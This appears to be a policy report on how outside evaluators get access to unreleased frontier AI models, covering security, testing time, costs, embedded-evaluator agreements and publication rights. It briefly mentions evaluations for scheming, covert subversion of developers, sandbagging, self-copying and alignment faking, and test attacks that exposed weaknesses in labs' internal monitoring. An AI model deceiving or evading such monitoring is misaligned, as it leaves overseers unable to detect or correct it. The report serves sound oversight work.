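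Secure enclaves are meant to let two parties work together without trusting each other with their secrets. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operators shouldn't be able to read. The company supplies the weights, the evaluator supplies private test questions, and the enclave releases only the results they have agreed on. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical way to protect these inputs, but didn't know whether they could handle models with billions of weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought such privacy tools probably needed to become more efficient before companies could rely on them at scale. Very skilled attackers may also infer secrets from an enclave's timing or power use, and an enclave can't protect secrets that the agreed results themselves reveal.

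Homomorphic encryption would let an evaluator run calculations on encrypted data, but Tlaie and Farrell say it is far from ready for modern language models. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights is much simpler, and lets the evaluator check that the company hasn't swapped the agreed model for a safer one. This protects the evaluation's credibility more than the company's secrets.

Vetting can keep out people with criminal records or close ties to a rival. METR checks the background and references of people it hires, but the March theft still began with a mistake by one of its researchers. Vetting does little to prevent mistakes, so Hurel and colleagues also recommend checking an evaluator's security before granting access.

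Contracts can require evaluators to delete data and to report breaches quickly, forbid them to collect outputs for distillation, restrict what they publish, and set penalties. This deters organisations with money and a reputation to lose, but not an anonymous attacker, and a lawsuit can't undo a leak of model weights. Tlaie and Farrell warn that legal safeguards shouldn't weaken protection for whistleblowers, which seems more pressing after the OpenAI dismissals.

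Logging records who used a model and what they did. It can help investigators reconstruct a breach and may discourage insiders, but it stops an attack only if someone notices in time, and METR's attacker had access for three weeks. A company that reads every prompt will also learn the evaluator's private tests. Automatic alerts for unusual volume, locations or spending would reveal less. Credentials should also expire on the day a project ends, since attackers can get in through forgotten accounts that nobody is watching.

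Hurel and colleagues assign all the technical protections they list, including two-factor login, to developers alone, and contracts to both sides. METR's experience suggests that evaluators need technical duties too. The developer could have offered a spending limit on the March key, but only METR could have kept the key off a personal server.

### More people or deeper access?

Stolen keys, phishing, forgotten accounts and badly isolated tests become more likely as more organisations get access. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach is then about 10% with five evaluators (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 64% with 50. The 2% figure is invented, but the overall risk would rise in a similar way if each new evaluator added any other small risk.

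The depth of access mainly affects how much damage a breach can do. An outsider can't steal weights without some route to them, tamper with a model without permission to change it, or reveal an architecture without learning about it. A single evaluator with unsupervised access to all of these could therefore pose a greater risk than many evaluators with capped access to prompts and outputs. Helpful-only models are the main exception. They are dangerous even through a simple interface, so the number of working keys matters most.

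Relying on very few evaluators is also risky. An organisation that works with four leading companies is a more valuable target than one that works with a single company, and it has more opportunities to carry know-how between companies. Using more evaluators, each working with fewer companies, would reduce that concentration but give attackers more places to try. If evaluators worked on the companies' own machines, they would keep little on their own systems, which would reduce both problems.

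The risk from outside evaluators is best compared with the risk companies already accept from their own staff and suppliers. If 1,000 employees can see a secret, giving six outsiders the same access under the same security rules raises that number by only 0.6%. Companies also face threats that excluding evaluators would not prevent. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #192* that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack through weaknesses in other companies' products, and Free Press Journal reports that police arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

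The security case against access is therefore weakest for vetted people who want to use an unreleased model in their own research, with its safeguards on and their spending capped. Giving many of them this access would probably be less risky than giving a few evaluators copies of the weights. But this assumes the model stays within its limits when it works as an agent. A company shouldn't expect outside researchers to contain a model that it can't contain on its own premises.

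## What do staff, computing costs and release schedules allow?

Even if every outside evaluator were perfectly secure, shortages of time and skilled people would limit what they could find. Computing power is a smaller obstacle in ordinary tests, but a large one when evaluators look for rare behaviour or hundreds of researchers want to use a model every day.

### How long evaluators get

Before a release, outside evaluators have usually had between a few days and three weeks with the model. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods given in companies' system cards and evaluators' own reports, including these:

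| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
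| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which is about the 20 business days that an EU code of practice considers appropriate for most tests. It gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August 2025, so the company had six days to act on them before the release. These periods may not be typical, because companies often don't disclose how long testers had.

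In one week, evaluators can run tests they have already built and find obvious problems. Charnock and colleagues say that even three weeks is usually too short to design new methods or rerun tests that failed. Apollo Research, for example, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, so it declined to give any formal assessment.

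METR can measure a time horizon in two or three weeks, and can sometimes complete a narrow investigation in that time. According to METR, the test attacks that exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring took three weeks each. One METR employee carried out the Anthropic test, and one worked with a Redwood Research employee on the OpenAI test.

With four weeks or more, evaluators can write tests for a particular model, debug them and run them enough times to get better statistics. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic gave it time to consider alternative explanations for the company's faster progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

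Long tests are hard to fit into current release schedules. Anthropic's 5.1 and 5.2 models came out about two months apart, so four weeks of testing before each release would take up nearly half the time between them.

### Checkpoint drift

Starting earlier creates another problem, because a model may change so much during a four-week test that the results no longer apply to the released version. METR, for instance, tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio has published biology scores for a model it calls only "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2".

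Such scores could be misleading if a developer added refusal training after an outside test, because the raw score could fall sharply while the model's knowledge stayed the same. On two of SecureBio's question sets, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, although they did better than the checkpoint on the ones they answered.

Evaluators can do the slow work on an early checkpoint and repeat a small part of it on the final one, but they can then detect only large changes. Suppose a model succeeds about half the time and evaluators make 200 attempts with each version. The difference between the two success rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25 / 200), or five percentage points, so a change of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4o, OpenAI gave testers more continuous access, through successive snapshots from early March 2024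 until late June, about six weeks after the launch.

Even the final version doesn't guarantee a good measurement, as METR (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Too few people and too much to read

METR had about 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that she blamed a shortage of talent, not of money. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, and it has since secured commitments of about $71 million.

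METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) is more positive, citing strong interest from candidates and new researchers from top PhD programmes. Both accounts can be true because demand for evaluators has grown so quickly. METR published at least eleven reviews, tests and investigations of companies or their models in 2026. It has placed six people at Anthropic, and placing six at each of the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* would take about two-thirds of a staff of 35.

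Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six people are far too few even for one company. In Global Security Mag, he predicts that the team at Anthropic will spend most of its capacity keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is right that six people can't check everything. But the three-week attacks on monitoring show that one or two people can find real faults in a well-chosen area, even though they can't vouch for the rest.

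The Hugging Face investigators had little choice but to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Semafor compares the length of the transcripts to about 10,000 novels. If a novel takes eight hours to read, three people working eight-hour days for six days could read 18 novels. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt described the agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

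A second AI reviewer didn't always help. Semafor reports that when one agent failed to identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as clearly malicious, another suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better results by changing their prompts, but they still believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

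Spot checks by people can catch false claims. If investigators check 60 randomly chosen claims and all are correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the claims are wrong. But these checks won't reveal important events that the agents left out. Investigators could estimate how often that happens by mixing in transcripts with known misconduct and counting how many the agents miss.

### What an agent test costs

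The computing cost of a test is roughly the number of tasks times the attempts per task, times the tokens per attempt, times the price per token. The following estimate is illustrative and uses assumed prices.

An evaluator has 200 tasks and makes five attempts at each. In every attempt the agent takes 100 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens written by the model and 1,000 tokens of results from its tools. The model writes 100,000 tokens in total. But it also rereads the growing record at every step, which adds up to about 10 million tokens. Assume a price of $50 per million tokens written, roughly the public price of GPT-6 Astra, and a discounted price of $1 per million tokens reread. One attempt then costs

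0.1 × $50 + 10 × $1 = $15,

and the whole test costs 200 × 5 × $15 = $15,000.

Longer tasks cost disproportionately more because the amount the model rereads grows with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the steps to 200 doubles what the model writes and quadruples what it rereads, so an attempt costs $50 and the test $50,000. Catching a one-in-10,000 behaviour takes 30,000 runs, which would cost $450,000 even with the shorter tasks.

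Testing complicated systems also requires more attempts. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variance. If the standard deviation of the results doubles, evaluators need four times as many attempts for the same precision.

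For a test of ordinary size, though, staff can easily cost more than tokens. Three researchers on METR's highest advertised salary would together earn about $116,000 in four weeks.

### Who pays, and does it matter?

METR accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. Its income comes from other donations and, in small part, from a contract with the European AI Office. But METR uses the companies' free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew its tokens after an unwelcome finding could disrupt more than METR's next evaluation of that company.

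METR now has enough money to resist some of this pressure. The tokens for the Hugging Face investigation were worth about $400,000, less than 1% of the funding METR had recently raised. A small university group would have much more trouble paying such a bill, and a company could limit the scope of that group's work by limiting its credits.

Other evaluators accept payment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results, but an assessor may still hope for another contract.

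Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for an embedded evaluation, while the nonprofits Anthropic is talking to about pilots would use their own money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Free credits seem a smaller problem than a partnership of that size, especially if the company commits a fixed amount in advance and can't withdraw it.

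### The developer's workload

An unreleased model usually isn't running on the servers that handle customers' requests, so engineers have to set up a separate connection for evaluators and keep it working while the model is still changing. If that connection fails overnight, evaluators with only a week may lose much of their testing time, so they need someone at the company who can fix it quickly.

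Investigations require other kinds of help. When Wijk and colleagues asked, OpenAI raised their rate limits for the second and third visits, and its staff assembled new sets of transcripts while the company's own inquiry was still under way. OpenAI said that, with the time and computing power available, it couldn't recover exactly when each agent acted. Charnock and colleagues add that companies may have few people experienced in setting up secure access, and that those people may be too busy. They suggest appointing a liaison to coordinate each evaluation.

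Interviews are probably a smaller burden. METR held about 15 with key Anthropic staff in eleven weeks. If ten outside teams each interviewed the same 15 people for an hour over that period, each person would spend ten hours in interviews, or less than an hour a week.

Some tests are too demanding for most outsiders to run. To learn how dangerous a criminal could make its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI did the harmful fine-tuning itself. It then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks, and their feedback changed the final procedure. A review like this needs much less computing than repeating the experiment, but the reviewers have to trust the developer's data.

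### Getting more from limited capacity

Standing access would relieve the shortage of time most. Evaluators who keep a working connection between releases can adapt their tests to each new checkpoint instead of starting from scratch a week before launch. METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* as an exercise to repeat periodically, and some of the work has already been reused. OpenAI only had to update its earlier answers to METR's questions for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

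Testers can have a long-running agreement with a developer and still get little time with a model. The US government's testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had an agreement with Anthropic since August 2024, but it had only one week of access to Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with the American and British bodies. To give testers enough time, such agreements would have to specify which models testers get and for how long.

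Reusable test pipelines mainly save engineering work. If all developers offered the same kind of connection, an evaluator could write a test once and run it on every new model. These pipelines can also keep the tests private. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind arrangement in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. It also describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute. This approach works best for fixed sets of questions. Agent tasks that last for hours are harder to package, and any fixed test becomes less useful once models score near the maximum.

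Companies and evaluators could start from shared standards instead of negotiating every detail, although standards don't increase the number of evaluators. AEF-1, a standard that METR helped to develop, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalls outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access.

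Public money could pay to train researchers and make them less dependent on company credits, but training takes years and current funding is small. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* puts CAISI's funding at $10 million, about a seventh of what METR raised in six months. Standing access looks like the best place to start, because companies could offer it now and it eases both the time limit and checkpoint drift.

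### How many outsiders could a developer serve?

OpenAI's four outside assessors will need very different amounts of its time. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, with about eight more planned for early 2027. METR's first assessment covers a single training run.

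A larger programme seems feasible. If each embedded team has six members and occupies two of the developer's employees, a company that assigned 20 employees could host ten teams, or 60 people. Remote users need less individual help, so five engineers might support 100 small research groups through a standard interface. These ratios are guesses, but a company with thousands of employees could plausibly serve dozens of embedded evaluators and a few hundred remote researchers. For now, it might have trouble finding ten qualified teams to embed.

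For remote researchers, computing would probably run short first. If 300 of them each used $1,000 worth of tokens a day at public prices, the total would be about $110 million a year. A developer could offer smaller token budgets, or cheaper access at times when its servers are less busy.

Evaluators and research users should probably have separate queues. Evaluators whose findings could affect an imminent release or the start of internal use should go first, particularly if nobody else can do the test. A lottery would suit research users better because it would stop the company from favouring friendly groups, but a lottery among evaluators could leave out the only team able to test for a particular biological risk.

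Some places should also go to newcomers, or the same few organisations will keep all the experience. The ModelTalk discussion refers to METR's "monopoly on trust" and raises the idea of "jury duty" for AI researchers, which presumably means qualified people would take turns as evaluators. This would spread the work and train more people. But someone called up for three weeks might spend the first week learning how the company's systems work.

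## Who gets access today, and on what terms?

Companies so far host only a few embedded evaluators and choose every one themselves, though they could probably host dozens. Six METR employees at Anthropic have the deepest access that any company has announced. OpenAI has signed narrower agreements with four organisations, and one of them, Apollo Research, is already arguing with the company in public about what Apollo may examine. Google, Meta and xAI have announced less. Academics and safety groups who want to use unreleased models in their own research can apply to very few programmes.

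### The right to block a finding

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its summary before publication. They informally understood that this review would only check for confidential material, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

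METR relied on such information for some of its main conclusions, including its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and its favourable view of OpenAI's monitoring. METR could freely publish only the parts based on information that had since become public.

A developer's right to block reports can mislead the public even if developers seldom use it. Suppose a fifth of all evaluations find a serious problem, and developers block half of those reports. Out of 100 evaluations, the public sees 80 favourable reports and 10 unfavourable ones, so serious problems appear in about 11% of published reports instead of 20%. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many evaluations took place. If developers announced each evaluation when it began, readers could at least notice a missing report.

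### Anthropic's three tiers

Under the agreement with METR that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, the company can't stop METR from publishing its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

The rules on talking to staff are also unusually open. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for off-limits categories such as model architecture.

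METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, which Channel NewsAsia describes as follows:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Named evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

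SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review. Starting cautiously makes sense in biology, where a published detail could help an attacker. But an evaluator hoping for better terms has a reason to avoid upsetting the company that sets them.

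Anthropic says that evaluators of the most advanced models need four things: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. The expertise includes noticing when a test has failed, for example because the model was pretending to be aligned. SecureBio's terms don't yet meet the publication condition. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, may not meet the independence condition, because Accenture and Anthropic have a large commercial partnership.

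The company compares its system to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR's daily presence resembles this, but the comparison fails on who is in charge, because a bank can't choose or remove its examiners.

Anthropic's terms improved quickly before the announcement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

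Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

Companies and evaluators also discussed having lab employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect trade secrets, but an observer could discourage staff from speaking candidly, and the ban would strain a field with few qualified people, especially if it applied to whole organisations.

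### OpenAI's pledge and its four pilots

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November and linked them to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary safety agreement between leading AI companies and the US government. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

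Apollo Research has the broadest question to answer, namely whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

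UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets and can query checkpoints. Apollo will also get results from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. These results include the rewards and the available reasoning.

In its first assessment, METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two organisations have agreed only provisionally to a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring.

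Transluce will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it can't publish results about models that remain internal. A second assessment, planned for 2027, would also cover how test results influence release decisions. That would be valuable because outsiders rarely learn whether a bad result changes anything.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will use its interpretability tools to monitor and debug training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it provides little independent scrutiny of the company.

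Apollo's publication terms are more detailed. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may redact confidential information, even evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can report what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo might be able to verify this from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can report facts that only OpenAI's staff know.

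The table compares these terms with Anthropic's for METR and with those under which METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | METR and GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the evaluator | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Scope | Mainly the model's abilities | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about covert subversion |
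| Models | Final version and one without guardrails | Internal systems, but not model architecture | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints |
| Staff contact | Written answers to METR's questions | Much as between colleagues | Authorised employees only |
| Duration | One pre-release evaluation | No end date reported | Four months |
| Payment | None, but METR uses free tokens | None, but METR uses free tokens | OpenAI generally offers assessors payment |
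| Redaction | OpenAI reviewed the whole summary | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including supporting evidence |
| Right to publish | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, with limits on evidence |

Apollo's agreement is a clear improvement on METR's terms in June, but it falls short of employee-level access. Mowshowitz notes that assessors can talk only to certain people, and objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Other researchers made similar criticisms in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

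OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says it developed the procedures with input from the assessors. It may give assessors more access than Anthropic does in one respect. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive source code if their work requires it, and source code could reveal the architecture that Anthropic withholds from METR.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

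Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI wasn't providing the access it had promised. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole evaluation as covering only one part of a single model's training. According to Infobae's summary of TechCrunch's early December reporting, outside experts thought this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their developers intend.

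Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision in public while talks continued.

Their accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Chen confirmed that the material came from reinforcement learning, which is one part of training. OpenAI had planned Apollo's work in two stages, so Meinke may be describing the initial offer accurately while Chen is right that it isn't final.

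The restriction matters because the four claims require different evidence. Records from one large reinforcement learning run could show whether that run rewarded subversion, and might help Apollo judge whether suspicious reasoning was detectable. Those records can't show what models did after staff began using them, so Apollo would need deployment records to assess the third claim. They also provide little evidence about other models. OpenAI announced in November that Apollo would draw on evidence from internal use as well as training, so permanently limiting Apollo to one run would contradict the company's description of the project.

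Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, concluded in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough for Apollo's task. It predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. This is plausible if the scope doesn't grow, but the project's terms were still being negotiated when Nightingale made its assessment.

Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. OpenAI hasn't said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong, and there is no date for Apollo's final report. It is unclear whether the other three organisations face the same limit. They either didn't answer TechCrunch or declined to comment, although Transluce had said at the start that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

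If the argument continues for weeks, it could use up much of a four-month project. Apollo and OpenAI could have avoided some of the argument by listing the models, training stages and deployment records in the agreement before they announced it.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report* in early 2026, on the same basis as Anthropic and OpenAI. METR says none of the four companies redacted information that was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This is reassuring, but it covers only one exercise with a one-month assessment window.

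In August 2026, Google also tried a different kind of outside test, in which the auditing nonprofit AVERI tested Gemini with prompts that Google couldn't see, while Google kept its model secret from AVERI. According to MINT Research, a hardware check called attestation helped show that the machine was running the agreed software. Google could redact only the parts of the code that the parties had agreed on.

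Evaluators usually have to send their private test questions to the developer in readable form. The thirty people who wrote the technical report knew of no case in which a developer had instead handed over a leading model's weights to keep the questions secret. AVERI's pilot offers a way around this problem, but it still required some trust in Google.

Meta had Apollo Research test the Muse Spark model for sabotage, deliberate underperformance, attempts to copy itself elsewhere, and awareness of being tested. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates the assessment to May 2026. These are serious tests for an outsider to run, but they don't require the access to staff and company practices that METR has at Anthropic.

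Less is public about xAI. METR's *Featured Research* lists it among the companies that have provided access and tokens, but xAI didn't take part in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

Companies appear to use even METR, the best-known evaluator, unevenly. Its published updates for 2026 include six reviews or tests devoted to Anthropic and two devoted to OpenAI, not counting the Hugging Face investigation, but none devoted to Google, Meta or xAI. This doesn't prove that those three refused access, since METR has limited staff and companies may use other evaluators.

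In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside testers. Another company said it used outside organisations but preferred not to identify them, so readers can't judge whether those testers are competent or independent.

### Government testers

Governments have access to models from more developers than most private evaluators do, but they still need the developers' agreement. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five developers. OpenAI says it was among the first companies to sign with both CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Such agreements don't ensure enough time with each model, as shown by the single week CAISI had with Claude Opus 4.6.

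The UK institute was excluded from testing Mythos 5.1 in September, which suggests that a developer's consent may not be enough to secure access either. About a month after the White House accord, the Trump administration lifted a block on sharing American models with the institute, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. The institute could then test the next Mythos model before its release.

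It therefore seems likely that US policy, and not only Anthropic's choice, kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers. A foreign evaluator may need permission from both the company and the company's government. The UK institute had years of experience and a working relationship with Anthropic, so a university abroad would probably find such a block even harder to overcome.

### Academics and other researchers

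Some academic programmes give researchers data about how people use a model but no access to the model itself. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes how Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each study about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from the Claude.ai chat service, and METR's came from Claude Code. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results, far longer than most evaluators get with a new model.

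Anthropic gave the researchers aggregate results rather than the conversations, and later published those results as 2,077 rows of data, roughly one for every 360 conversations. Sharing only aggregates protects users' privacy and still lets researchers study which tasks people give to Claude. But a researcher who suspects that a category is misleading can't open a few conversations to check. The samples also left out business customers and people who use Claude through the API, so the data shows little about how companies use Claude.

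Trusted-access programmes, such as those for Astra and Mythos, let vetted people use a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one for biology, developed with the US government.

Ordinary users have gained some access too. They can use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic says its newest cybersecurity filters block 60% fewer harmless requests than before. This may be enough for defenders who only need to find and fix flaws.

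Trusted access programmes mainly help people whose work fits a recognised field such as biology or cybersecurity. Safety researchers who study automated AI development have met similar restrictions but seem to have no equivalent programme. The existing programmes also do not give researchers access to models that only company staff are using so far.

Current arrangements are worst for people who want to use an unreleased model every day for their own safety research. Embedded assessments don't give them that access, because the host company agrees only to a particular investigation of itself. A small group with an excellent idea for detecting deception could have no way to test it on the newest model until the company releases the model.

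### Speed, trust and experiment

Voluntary access can change quickly. OpenAI signed its four agreements 65 days after Altman's pledge, which followed a promise by Anthropic. Such competition can improve the terms without a new law, at least while companies want to look more open than their rivals.

Companies may also be more willing to share secrets with evaluators they choose and trust. Anthropic had worked with METR on several risk reports before it gave METR employees company computers and office space. It might have resisted giving the same access to strangers, or told its staff to say as little as possible to them.

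The companies and evaluators are still learning which arrangements work. In 2026 they tried on-site teams, tests with hidden prompts and an incident investigation that grew from two days to six. METR supports trying such methods without the friction of formal oversight. If a law had been passed in 2024, it might have required only short tests before release, which many evaluators now consider inadequate.

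### Selection, dependence and withdrawal

A company that can choose an evaluator it trusts can also avoid a difficult one. It can get gentler scrutiny even from a respected group by asking that group only a narrow question, as critics say OpenAI did with METR.

An evaluator's other business can also bias its work. Apollo Research is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and makes a tool called Watcher for monitoring coding agents, according to its *About Apollo*. If it wanted to sell Watcher to AI companies, it might hesitate to offend them. It might also gain from drawing attention to weak monitoring, which could bias it in the other direction. Apollo's public criticism of OpenAI suggests that it is willing to offend at least one important company.

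Even an evaluator that accepts no payment depends on developers for future access. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They said that, apart from these edits, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

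They were open about the problem, but nobody can compare the published report with the one they would have written if OpenAI had been required to give them access. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter from evaluators that calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

A developer can also suspend access at a critical time. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after disclosing incidents in July 2026. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* says the company resumed them after strengthening its own systems and imposing new requirements on outside testers. Anthropic had good reason to stop tests that might harm other people, and it briefly paused some internal testing too. But Anthropic alone made the decision, and a company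 with worse motives could use the same justification to keep evaluators away after an embarrassing incident.

Better contracts could reduce some of these problems. A company could commit to a fixed period of access, agree in advance on when it may suspend tests, and let evaluators publish the reason if it ends a project early. Evaluators with such contracts would be freer to criticise the company, but the terms would not help evaluators it had never invited.

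## Does any law guarantee access, and what would a guarantee need to say?

No law yet gives outside researchers a right to test or use an unreleased AI model. The European Commission can demand access for itself and for experts it appoints, and from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. Neither rule helps researchers unless the regulator or the company chooses them. EU law does give researchers a similar right against large online platforms, and its short history shows what an AI version would have to do better.

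### The EU's power to examine models

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers must comply or face fines. Under the Act, these can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

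Under a draft of its detailed rules, described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the Commission could request access to model weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model, among other things. Each request would have to specify the components and conditions of access.

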